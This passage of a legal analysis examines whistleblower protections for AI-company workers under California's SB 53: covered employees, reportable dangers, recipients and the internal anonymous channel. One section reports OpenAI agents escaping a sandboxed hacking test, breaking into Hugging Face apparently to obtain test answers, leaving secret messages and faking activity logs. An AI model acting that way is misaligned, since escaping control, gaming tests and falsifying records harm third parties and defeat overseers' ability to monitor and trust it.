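Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers offered few details. In interviews around the letter, Kokotajlo's one specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

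A worker who says confidentiality prevents them from sharing alarming evidence might be telling the truth, but someone with no such evidence could say the same, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. A regulator or independent expert who received the evidence in confidence could check the claim without publishing it.

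## Who is protected under SB 53?

SB 53 divides a frontier developer's employees into two groups. Covered employees, whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of certain disasters, may report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. All other employees may report only violations of law, which now include violations of SB 53. The engineer who found that her company's model would plan cyberattacks has to work out which group she belongs to from one line of the statute.

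### The two tiers

Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Section 1107.1 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees for reporting a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, to one of the recipients it lists.

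Other employees get their rights from section 1102.5. Under section 1107.1(j), the new rules do not limit section 1102.5, and these employees may still report violations of SB 53, including violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. For example, an accountant who learns that her company fired a safety researcher for going to the Attorney General could report it.

Section 1102.5 also protects suspected whistleblowers and whistleblowers' relatives, which the new section does not. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, because in the San Francisco Bay Area both partners in a couple often work in AI. If a safety researcher reports a danger that breaks no law and the company fires her husband, who works there too, neither section clearly protects him.

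According to LawAI, both sections apply only to employment contracts governed by California law. A researcher in the same company's London office would have to rely on UK law.

### How wide is the covered group?

The definition depends on the term "critical safety incident". In the whistleblower chapter it means any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or loss of property.
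- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

These events determine who is covered, not what covered employees may report. A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53 that has hurt nobody, such as a misleading statement. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's last-minute changes, therefore overstated the limit when it reported in December 2025 that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only when harm has already happened.

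The widest reading LawAI considers would cover a substantial share of a company's staff, because so many people have some part in preventing one of the four events. The narrowest would cover only safety team members who deal specifically with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide.

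Courts must construe the statute liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the worker. But the Legislature replaced "employee" with "covered employee" late in the bill's passage, and a reading that includes nearly everybody would make that change pointless. The words "responsible for" also seem stricter than the alternatives. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, used almost the same phrase to limit which contractors it protected, but it required only that they be "involved with" assessing, managing or addressing the risk.

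An employer's notices may help a worker tell whether she is covered. Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving them a written notice each year that they acknowledge. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who should receive it, so getting one is good evidence that the company thought the employee was covered. But a company cannot exclude someone by leaving her off its mailing list, since the definition depends on what she is responsible for.

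A company might be able to remove a worker's protection under SB 53 by changing her job. If it closes a safety team and moves the members to product work, they probably lose their right to report dangers they discover afterwards that break no law. Transferring a worker to punish her for a report would itself be retaliation, but a reorganisation that happened before any report would not.

### Three employees

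SB 53 most clearly covers members of teams that test models for catastrophic risks, and the engineer with the cyberattack results may well be on one. If so, her job is to assess the risk of critical safety incidents, so even the narrow reading includes her. A company might argue that only her manager, who approves the results, is "responsible", but this argument is weak because the definition lists assessing separately from managing. If she sued, the dispute would mainly be about whether her belief was reasonable, rather than whether the law covers her.

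An information-security engineer who guards model weights has a good case for protection. The whistleblower chapter counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or loss of property, and loss of property is by far the most likely of these. The definition that governs companies' reports to the state covers a theft only if it causes death or injury. Large frontier developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, so her employer's framework may treat her work as part of managing catastrophic risk.

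An employee who secures the payroll system is a harder case. A thief might reach the model weights through payroll, so that employee does in some sense address the risk, but by that logic so does everyone who keeps a password safe. A court would have to draw the line without guidance from the statute.

The third is an engineer who trains models to write better code and accidentally discovers a danger, such as a model that has started giving expert help with biological weapons. She may clearly report any violation of law that she reasonably suspects. Whether she may report the danger itself is doubtful, because "responsible for" describes an employee's duties, and finding a risk by accident doesn't make it part of her job. She could argue that company policy requires all staff to flag safety problems, or that she regularly helps with safety tests. A court would then have to decide whether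 her job description or her actual work counts, and how much safety work is enough.

The engineer could tell a colleague on the safety team what she found, and the colleague may report it. But section 1107.1 protects the colleague for reporting it, not the engineer for passing it on. If the company has also misled the public about the risk, she may report that instead, using the danger she found as evidence.

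### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 does not protect contractors as such, because its definition begins with "an employee". A contract red-teamer may therefore be excluded even if they run the same tests as an employed safety engineer. Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors as such either, but New York's section 740 covers them.

A contractor who tests AI models may still legally be an employee, whatever her contract calls her. California's Labor Code treats a person who works for pay as an employee unless the hiring company proves that she is free from its control, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent business of her own in that line of work. There are exceptions for some professions and some contracts between businesses. An AI developer that releases models every few months would struggle to prove that testing them is outside its usual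 business. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. Ganz and Koch also think, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, that a good lawyer could get certain contractors covered by SB 53.

If the red-teamer works through a staffing agency, the agency is her employer, and she would have to show that the AI company is her employer too. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, suggests that developers review their contracts with suppliers as well as with their own staff, because California defines employees broadly and can hold several companies liable as joint employers. The joint-employer argument does not help a red-teamer who takes on a few weeks' work for several companies.

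Employees of outside evaluators are in an even weaker position. They work for a separate organisation that tests a developer's model, choose their own methods and have no claim to be on the developer's staff. SB 53 binds only frontier developers, so its ban on retaliation does not apply to the evaluator, and it does not stop the developer from ending the evaluator's contract. Ganz and Koch add that non-disclosure agreements can bar evaluators from taking concerns to the developer's board or to a regulator.

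Section 1102.5 does protect her from her own employer if she tells a government agency that the developer has broken the law, because the section does not require the lawbreaker to be her employer. It does not protect her if the danger she reports is lawful. Another California bill, AB 1405, would set up a register of AI auditors, and according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* it would limit what a registered auditor may do to stop its staff from reporting. That limit would not require the developer to keep using an auditor whose staff had reported it.

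### Someone who left last month

SB 53 does not mention former employees, although the right-to-warn letter named them alongside current ones. Section 1107 refers in the present tense to an employee "responsible for" risk, and people who have left the company no longer have that responsibility.

A former employee's protection depends on when she made her report. If she reported while she was a covered employee and the company fired her for it, she can sue after leaving, because the company punished her while she worked there. If she reported after leaving, the text of SB 53 gives her little basis for a claim.

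SB 53 may also not protect a worker from retaliation that happens after she leaves the company. In *Hansen v. California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2008), a California appeal court rejected a section 1102.5 claim because the worker was no longer an employee when the alleged retaliation took place. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to SB 53, which also uses the word "employee". The worker could cite *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), in which the US Supreme Court held that "employees" in federal discrimination law's retaliation rule includes former employees, partly because employers could otherwise retaliate freely against people who had left. That ruling does not bind a California court interpreting a California statute, though SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally would help her.

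SB 53 probably does not protect people who speak up after leaving a company, and may not protect people whom the company punishes after they leave. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI's threat to bar former staff from share sales was this kind of punishment.

Two rules give some limited protection to employees who leave. A frontier developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This arguably includes an exit agreement signed on the employee's last day, even though its effects come later. Section 1102.5 also prohibits a new employer from punishing an employee for a protected report made in an earlier job.

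### How the group shrank

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first tried to regulate these companies with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have protected all employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. Newsom then appointed a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

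An early version of SB 53, from April 2025, would have protected any employee who reported a critical risk (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53*, 2025). The bill's sponsors argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a danger, and did not single out safety staff. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. As late as 2 September, a summary for legislators described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers" (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

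Wiener's amended bill of 5 September dropped contractors and limited the right to report catastrophic risks to covered employees, but it extended the whistleblower rules to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The change came a week before the final votes, which left little time for objections. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) lists no amendment to the definition of covered employees.

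It is not clear who asked for contractors to be removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among several concessions intended "to address opposition concerns" and says it would leave red-teamers and auditors without protection, but does not name the opponents who wanted it. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener, he said he could not recall the details, and his office said it was unable to answer. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

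The most informative account comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if insiders revealed proprietary information. He said that if the law protected too many people, far more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Gandhi had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's influence on the bill, but he named no company. Anthropic gave Wiener's office "technical assistance", according to a spokesman, and Wiener also talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies. Neither fact shows that Anthropic or TechNet asked for the narrower definition.

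Three business groups, including TechNet and CalChamber, publicly opposed any special rule for AI. They argued that existing law already protected reports of illegal acts and gave employers a clear standard, and that people in research disagree in good faith about what counts as a risk. This is a reasonable objection to letting anyone report lawful dangers, but it doesn't explain why an employee should be able to report them when a contractor with the same evidence cannot.

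### Are safety staff better informed?

LawAI offers the best argument for protecting only a narrow group. Employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge it, so their reports should be better informed. A state office with few AI experts could waste a lot of time on alarms raised by people who misunderstood a test result.

But the requirement of reasonable cause to believe already screens out many unfounded reports, such as one based on a marketing assistant's vague fear. An engineer who had seen the results might meet it. The restriction on job role therefore mostly excludes people who have good evidence but don't hold a covered job.

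The argument also does not justify leaving out contractors and evaluators, who are often experts in these risks. Ganz and Koch consider outside evaluators best placed to oversee models because they do not face the same conflicts of interest as insiders. The committee's own examples of people who lost protection are red-teamers and auditors, whose job is to assess risk.

The worry about trade secrets is more serious, but SB 53 deals with much of it in other ways. It protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to other parts of government.

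Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that SB 53's qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive, and that the law lacks comprehensive definitions of employee and employer. A worker has to judge whether the law protects her before any court has ruled on the question, and if she guesses wrong she could lose her job without a remedy.

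### Which companies does SB 53 bind?

A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations to do so. A company that only adapts someone else's model does not qualify unless it uses that many operations itself.

On 26 January 2026 LawAI wrote that the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that only OpenAI was a large one. This list was conservative even then. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computing power they use, so a developer can cross the threshold without outsiders knowing.

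Anthropic is missing from the list, although it told the Legislature in a September 2025 letter that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". It also named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as frontier labs and said the law would hold all covered models to the same standard. Anthropic was writing in support of the bill and gave no figures for computing power. But Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each have annual revenue far above $500 million, so any of them that has crossed the computing threshold is also a large frontier developer.

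xAI probably belongs among the large developers too. The revenue test includes companies under common control, and Musk also controls SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year. In October 2026 it is reasonable to treat OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as large frontier developers. Meta, which also trains models at great expense, is a likely fifth, while Microsoft's position is less certain because it has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

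The uncertainty matters to workers because only large frontier developers must set up the internal channel or comply with a published framework. A worker who is reasonably mistaken about a danger is still protected, but the statute has no similar provision for a worker who is mistaken about her employer's size or computing power.

The business groups also objected that the thresholds ignore small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their claim that the bill binds only companies with at least $500 million in revenue is wrong for the whistleblower rules, but they were right that the computing power threshold can exclude such companies. If a start-up trains a specialised biology model with a tenth of the required computing power, its safety staff are protected only by section 1102.5, however dangerous the model is. California's Department of Technology must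 recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them.

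## Which disclosures does SB 53 protect, and to whom?

Section 1107.1(a) protects a covered employee's report to any of a few listed recipients if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

The test for violations does not require any minimum level of harm. For example, a large frontier developer that rewrites its safety framework and does not publish the new version within 30 days has broken the rules, even if the change endangers nobody. The test for dangers is much harder to pass because it has several conditions, and the employee must reasonably believe that every one is met.

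### What counts as a reportable danger

Catastrophic risk is a defined term, so its whole definition becomes part of the test. With the definition written out, the text that the California Legislature enacted requires a reasonable belief that:

- the danger comes from the company's developing, storing, using or deploying a model
- the danger is specific and substantial
- the risk behind it is foreseeable and material
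- the model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage
- all of this harm would come from a single incident
- in that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it

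The employee needs a reasonable belief about all of this, but she does not have to be right. Section 1102.5 uses the same standard, although Tech Policy Press objects that it requires more than a good-faith concern and calls it a departure from standard whistleblower law. SB 53 is unusual in how many things she must reasonably believe.

The definition sets the severity of the incident at 50 people but gives no number for its likelihood, which it covers only with the words "foreseeable and material." Most people would call a one-in-a-hundred chance of thousands of deaths material, but a company could argue that a one-in-a-million chance is not. "Specific" presumably means that the employee can say what the model might do and how it would hurt people. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify.

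The definition also excludes three kinds of risk:

- risk from information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model
- risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm
- risk from lawful activity of the federal government

Tech Policy Press objects to the exclusion for lawful federal government activity because such activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. A covered employee who thinks a lawful military use of her company's model could kill hundreds of civilians cannot rely on the danger test.

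A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion either. If a cyberattack cost its victims $200 million in repairs and lost data, and their shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count.

The single-incident condition may exclude more risks than it first appears to. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not arise from one incident, so the risk might not be reportable. The statute does not define "incident", so if a model acting on its own extorted money from ten thousand small businesses over six months, lawyers for the employee and the company would disagree about whether that was one incident or ten thousand.

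### Two sets of definitions

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" twice, in the Labor Code for whistleblowers and in the Business and Professions Code for the companies' own duties. The definitions are nearly identical, but they differ in which models they cover and how they treat property.

| | Whistleblower chapter | Transparency chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any foundation model | Only frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations |
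| Theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it causes | Death, injury, or damage to or loss of property | Death or injury |
| Meaning of "property" | No definition | Tangible or intangible property |

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A covered employee may therefore report a danger from one of her company's smaller general models, even though the company must publish risk assessments only for frontier models. A misleading claim about the smaller model's risks would not violate SB 53. Neither chapter covers a narrow model, such as one trained only on genetic sequences, however dangerous it is.

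The whistleblower chapter does not define "property", which could matter in a cyberattack, where most of the damage may be to data. A court would probably apply the transparency chapter's definition, since both chapters belong to the same act. A company could argue that the whistleblower chapter adopts three other definitions by name but not this one.

If a thief takes a model's weights and the company loses only money, the company does not have to tell the state, so its silence is not a violation that an employee could report. She may still report the theft itself as a danger if she reasonably believes the thief could use the model to cause a catastrophe. LawAI criticises a related gap in SB 53, which does not protect a warning about the risk of a critical safety incident as such. To be protected, a security engineer who expects a theft must show that it could lead to a catastrophe or that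 the company is breaking the security promises in its framework.

### Permitted recipients

A covered employee may report to:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- anyone with authority over her, such as her manager
- another covered employee with the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem

Tech Policy Press finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the United States'. The rest of the law suggests it means California's, because it requires that official to report to the Legislature each year on what covered employees have disclosed. The distinction matters little to workers, because SB 53 also protects disclosures to federal authorities, which include the US Attorney General.

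An employee may also call the whistleblower hotline that the state Attorney General runs for every industry. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority and must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. LawAI writes that reports to the Attorney General don't have to be kept confidential, which seems to overlook the hotline's protection during that review.

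A colleague who receives a report must also be a covered employee, unless she has authority over the person reporting. Someone who tells a company lawyer or personnel investigator about a danger that breaks no law could therefore be unprotected, because the recipient's job may have nothing to do with critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate, but only if they concern a violation of law.

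SB 53 does not define "federal authority." LawAI thinks the phrase is broad but may not include members of Congress. A single senator cannot order a company to do anything, which supports the narrow reading. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly protects disclosures to members and committees of Congress, so a company could argue that the California Legislature would have named them if it had meant to include them. The employee could rely on SB 53's instruction to courts to construe it liberally, and a committee with subpoena power would more easily qualify as an authority than one of its members. Until a court decides, a federal agency is the safer choice. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, but section 1107.1 does not require the recipient to be able to act on the report.

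The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although companies must report critical safety incidents to it. The statute contains no explanation for this. The Attorney General has a similar role in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which would have protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are instead meant to collect information about incidents, most of which must already have caused harm to be reportable. The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to other state agencies, so a warning can still reach the emergency officials.

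SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but Section 1107.1 does not protect an employee who makes such a report. Section 1102.5 does, because the office is a government agency, but only if she reasonably believes that the information reveals a violation of law.

### A danger expected to kill 40 people

Suppose a safety researcher thinks a model acting on its own could sabotage a chemical plant's controls, and her best estimate is 40 deaths. LawAI reads the statute as suggesting that even a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report.

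Her position is better than this suggests, because the threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, and an accident that kills 40 people will usually seriously injure more than ten others. Her estimate is also only the middle of a range. If she thinks the accident could kill anywhere from 10 to 200 people, there is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, and the statute's test is based on the risk rather than the average. She would clearly fall short of the threshold only if something capped the harm, for instance if the plant were remote and had 40 people in it.

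### Expert help with a biological weapon

A model that gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon comes closest to what the Legislature had in mind. The danger counts even if a person would release the weapon, because this part of the definition does not require the model to act alone. An employee can report the danger before the model's release, since developing or storing a model is enough. But the risk must be material given what the company is doing about it. If she knows that the company has locked the model away until it can remove that ability, her case is weaker than if it plans to release the model next week.

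The company's best argument would be that everything in the model's answers is already in published papers. But the exclusion applies only to information available in substantially similar form, and scattered papers are not the same as instructions that correct a beginner's mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew this distinction in its analysis of the bill, noting that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making one. The employee should therefore compare the model's answers with what a determined person could find without it.

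### A billion-dollar cyberattack directed by a person

SB 53's danger test covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, a condition the test does not apply to weapons. It therefore excludes an attack in which a criminal directs the model throughout, however much damage the attack does.

If an engineer's tests show only that a model, with a little coaxing, will plan an attack on critical infrastructure for a human to carry out, she has probably not found a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. She would need evidence that the model could carry out the attack largely by itself. It is unclear how much human involvement is "meaningful". For example, an attacker who picks a target and leaves the model to work for three days has given it an order but barely supervised it.

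She could also argue that a model that ignores its safeguards has escaped its developer's control, but that stretches the words, because the user got around the safeguards and the model did what he asked. She may do better under the violation test. Many safety frameworks set limits on a model's hacking ability whether or not a person directs the model. If her company released the model in breach of such a limit, she can report the breach without showing that the attack would be autonomous. The company might answer that SB 53 enforces frameworks only where they deal with catastrophic risk, but the duty to comply with the framework contains no such exception.

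### A misleading system card

A system card describes a new model's tests, abilities and limits, and the developer publishes it with the model. SB 53 lets companies use it for the transparency report they must publish when they release a frontier model. An employee might read in the card that the model "showed no significant ability" to help with biological weapons, but know that it showed significant ability in two of five tests.

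An employee who reports a misleading statement does not need to predict any deaths, but SB 53 bans only misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company deals with it. An exaggerated claim about a model's coding skill would not violate SB 53. It might still be a deceptive business practice, which section 1102.5 would allow her to report.

The ban also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The employee may not know what the executives believed, but because the exemption requires both conditions, she can rely on evidence that the statement was unreasonable, such as an email in which the testing team sent the results to the people writing the card.

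Leaving out the two tests could be a separate violation, because a large frontier developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the claim and believed it was in compliance. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An OpenAI employee who had reported the same concern could be protected even if the company was right, provided her reading of the rules and the facts was reasonable.

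### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off and no direct internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Suppose an OpenAI safety employee had worked this out on 14 July and told the Attorney General before either company made its announcement.

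The agents attacked another company without human direction and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the behaviours in the danger test. The harm was small, as Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to customers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But the test concerns the harm that could happen, so the employee would have to argue that the same behaviour could foreseeably cost over $1 billion in a single incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider the break-in far from mass injury or damage on that scale. They were asking whether OpenAI had to report the incident, whereas the employee needs only a reasonable belief about the danger, so she would have a fair but uncertain case.

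The violation test would have given her little help at that stage. By 14 July OpenAI had probably not missed the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, and it probably never had to report one. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, could have applied. At a hearing on 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

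KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes part of this gap to an express exclusion for the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the evidence of deception was unclear in July. It became stronger in late August, when METR's investigation found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The hardest condition to meet is still that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

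The employee's best protection would probably have come from section 1102.5, which does not require a catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers is a federal crime. Prosecutors would have trouble showing that OpenAI intended the break-in, but Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct. An employee who saw agents using stolen passwords on someone else's servers could reasonably believe that the information disclosed a violation of law, even if no prosecutor ever brought a case. Any OpenAI employee under California law could have made that report to any government agency, whether or not she worked on safety.

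California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He did not need a breach of SB 53 to act. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

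In October, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invited anyone with information about the incident under investigation, or similar cybersecurity incidents or risks, to come forward. That invitation covers more disclosures than sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 protect. Neither section forbids an employer to fire an employee for reporting a risk that involves no violation of law and falls short of a catastrophe.

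### Is the threshold too high?

LawAI and Tech Policy Press both expect the threshold to deter people from reporting. LawAI argues that AI risks are new and probabilistic, so hardly anyone can calculate the exact harm. It calls the 50-person figure unprecedented. Tech Policy Press adds that companies tend to seize on such qualifications in court and read them as narrowly as they can. An employee with good evidence of a danger may keep quiet because she cannot be sure of the number.

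The business groups that opposed the whistleblower chapter wanted an even stricter standard. They called "specific and substantial danger" too subjective and asked for a bright-line rule. Some limit is justified because a report about a danger that breaks no law may reveal the most valuable secrets of a company that has done nothing wrong. Protecting every such report would also make it hard for companies to discuss an unfinished model's faults frankly.

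The threshold of "more than 50 people" does not give business groups the certainty they asked for, because victims can be counted after an accident but not before one. An employee who fears a serious attack can nearly always say honestly that it might hurt more than 50 people, and a company would struggle to show that this belief was unreasonable. The threshold will therefore probably exclude few reports in court, but it may discourage many workers who read the statute without a lawyer.

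The list of behaviours excludes more, and its limits are clearer, since a worker can usually tell whether a person would direct the attack. But it draws the line in the wrong place for cyberattacks, because victims lose as much when a criminal directs the model as when the model acts alone. A rule that covered specific and substantial dangers of death or serious injury, without a minimum number, would be no vaguer than the present one and much easier to apply. The employee would still need reasonable cause for her belief, which would exclude the speculative complaints that employers fear.

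California may change the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI asked for stricter rules after the break-in, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November. The Legislature could help whistleblowers without amending section 1107.1, because every duty it adds to the transparency chapter gives employees another violation to report. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report a loss of control even when it harms nobody. Under that rule, an employee who saw her company conceal one could report the concealment without estimating how many people might die.

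## How does SB 53's anonymous internal channel work?

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires every large frontier developer to give its covered employees a way to report anonymously to the company. The channel must cover the same catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 that they may report to officials. Reports go only to the company, whereas the right-to-warn letter proposed an anonymous process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

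### From the first report to the boardroom

Suppose the engineer who found that her company's model would plan cyberattacks works on its safety team. Further tests convince her that the model could, without human supervision, carry out an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage. The company plans to release the model anyway. On 2 April she submits an anonymous report.

Under section 1107.1(e), whose text FindLaw reproduces, she can do this if she believes in good faith that her information indicates such a danger. She does not have to attach her test results or show that her belief is well founded.

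The company must then send her a monthly update on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response. SB 53 does not separately require the company to investigate, so that duty follows only from the duty to report progress. It also sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and no minimum content for the updates. A company could write "the review is continuing" every month for half a year, although it would then struggle to argue that its process was reasonable.

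At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this the channel's most important feature, because the board learns what worries the staff and can check how the people running the channel respond. The reporting also makes it harder for a director to claim later that nobody had mentioned the danger. But a company could comply by telling its board at the end of June, when the public might already have been using the engineer's model for more than two months.

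If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share the report with that person. For example, the engineer might write that the chief technology officer approved the release after seeing her results. The company would not have to show him her report, but the statute does not expressly forbid it from doing so. The exception covers only the quarterly report, so if the same officer supervises the people who open new reports, he could read hers on the day it arrives.

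A court might decide that such a process was not "reasonable", but SB 53 does not define the word. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), from the legal publisher CEB, recommends that channels be accessible, confidential and monitored by trained staff. LawAI worries about channels run by in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit either arrangement.

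### How workers learn about the channel

A frontier developer can notify covered employees of their rights by posting a notice in its workplaces or by sending a yearly letter. If it posts the notice, it must also give an equivalent to new covered employees and, periodically, to remote ones. Greenberg Traurig describes posting and the letter as one combined duty owed to all employees, but the statute requires only one, and only for covered employees. At a large frontier developer, the notice should mention the internal channel, because the right to use it comes from the same section.

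The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, writes in its appeal *AI Companies* that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors it interviewed did not know of their company's internal system or did not understand it. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on it. The interviewees may trust their employers less than most workers do, but anyone who fears being singled out for asking about the system has a reason not to ask. Notices by poster or yearly letter avoid this problem, because nobody records who reads a poster and every covered employee has to acknowledge the letter.

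### Good faith and reasonable cause

One of the engineer's colleagues on the safety team hears from one person at lunch that another new model can design dangerous pathogens. He has seen no test results, but he is sincerely alarmed, so he may use the internal channel. If the company works out who he is and fires him, section 1107.1(a) protects him only if he had reasonable cause to believe that the danger existed, and a rumour may not be enough. LawAI points out that an employee without reasonable cause can use the channel legitimately and still have no claim under that subsection.

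It makes sense to let employees use the channel to report things they cannot yet prove, because a mistaken internal report takes up some of the company's time but reveals nothing to outsiders. However, an employee with thin evidence has to rely mostly on his anonymity for protection. He could make the untested argument that a process is not "reasonable" if the company punishes people for using it in good faith, and that his dismissal would therefore breach section 1107.1(e).

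Even the engineer with strong evidence could face a dispute over whether her report went to a recipient listed in section 1107.1(a), because the compliance officer who opens it may not be one. She would have a good answer, since someone whose job includes handling reports of catastrophic risk is arguably responsible for addressing that risk and so a covered employee, and the officers who read the quarterly report have authority over her. For violations of law, LawAI thinks section 1102.5 protects any employee who uses the channel, because the people who run it must have authority to discover violations. But SB 53 does not require a company to let employees who are not covered use the channel.

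OpenAI promises more than the statute in one respect. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". The colleague who heard the rumour could easily meet that test, because he only has to believe reasonably that someone should look into it. But he would struggle to enforce the promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so, and finds no binding language in OpenAI's. Standard American employment contracts also usually let the company dismiss people at will.

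### What would make anonymity verifiable?

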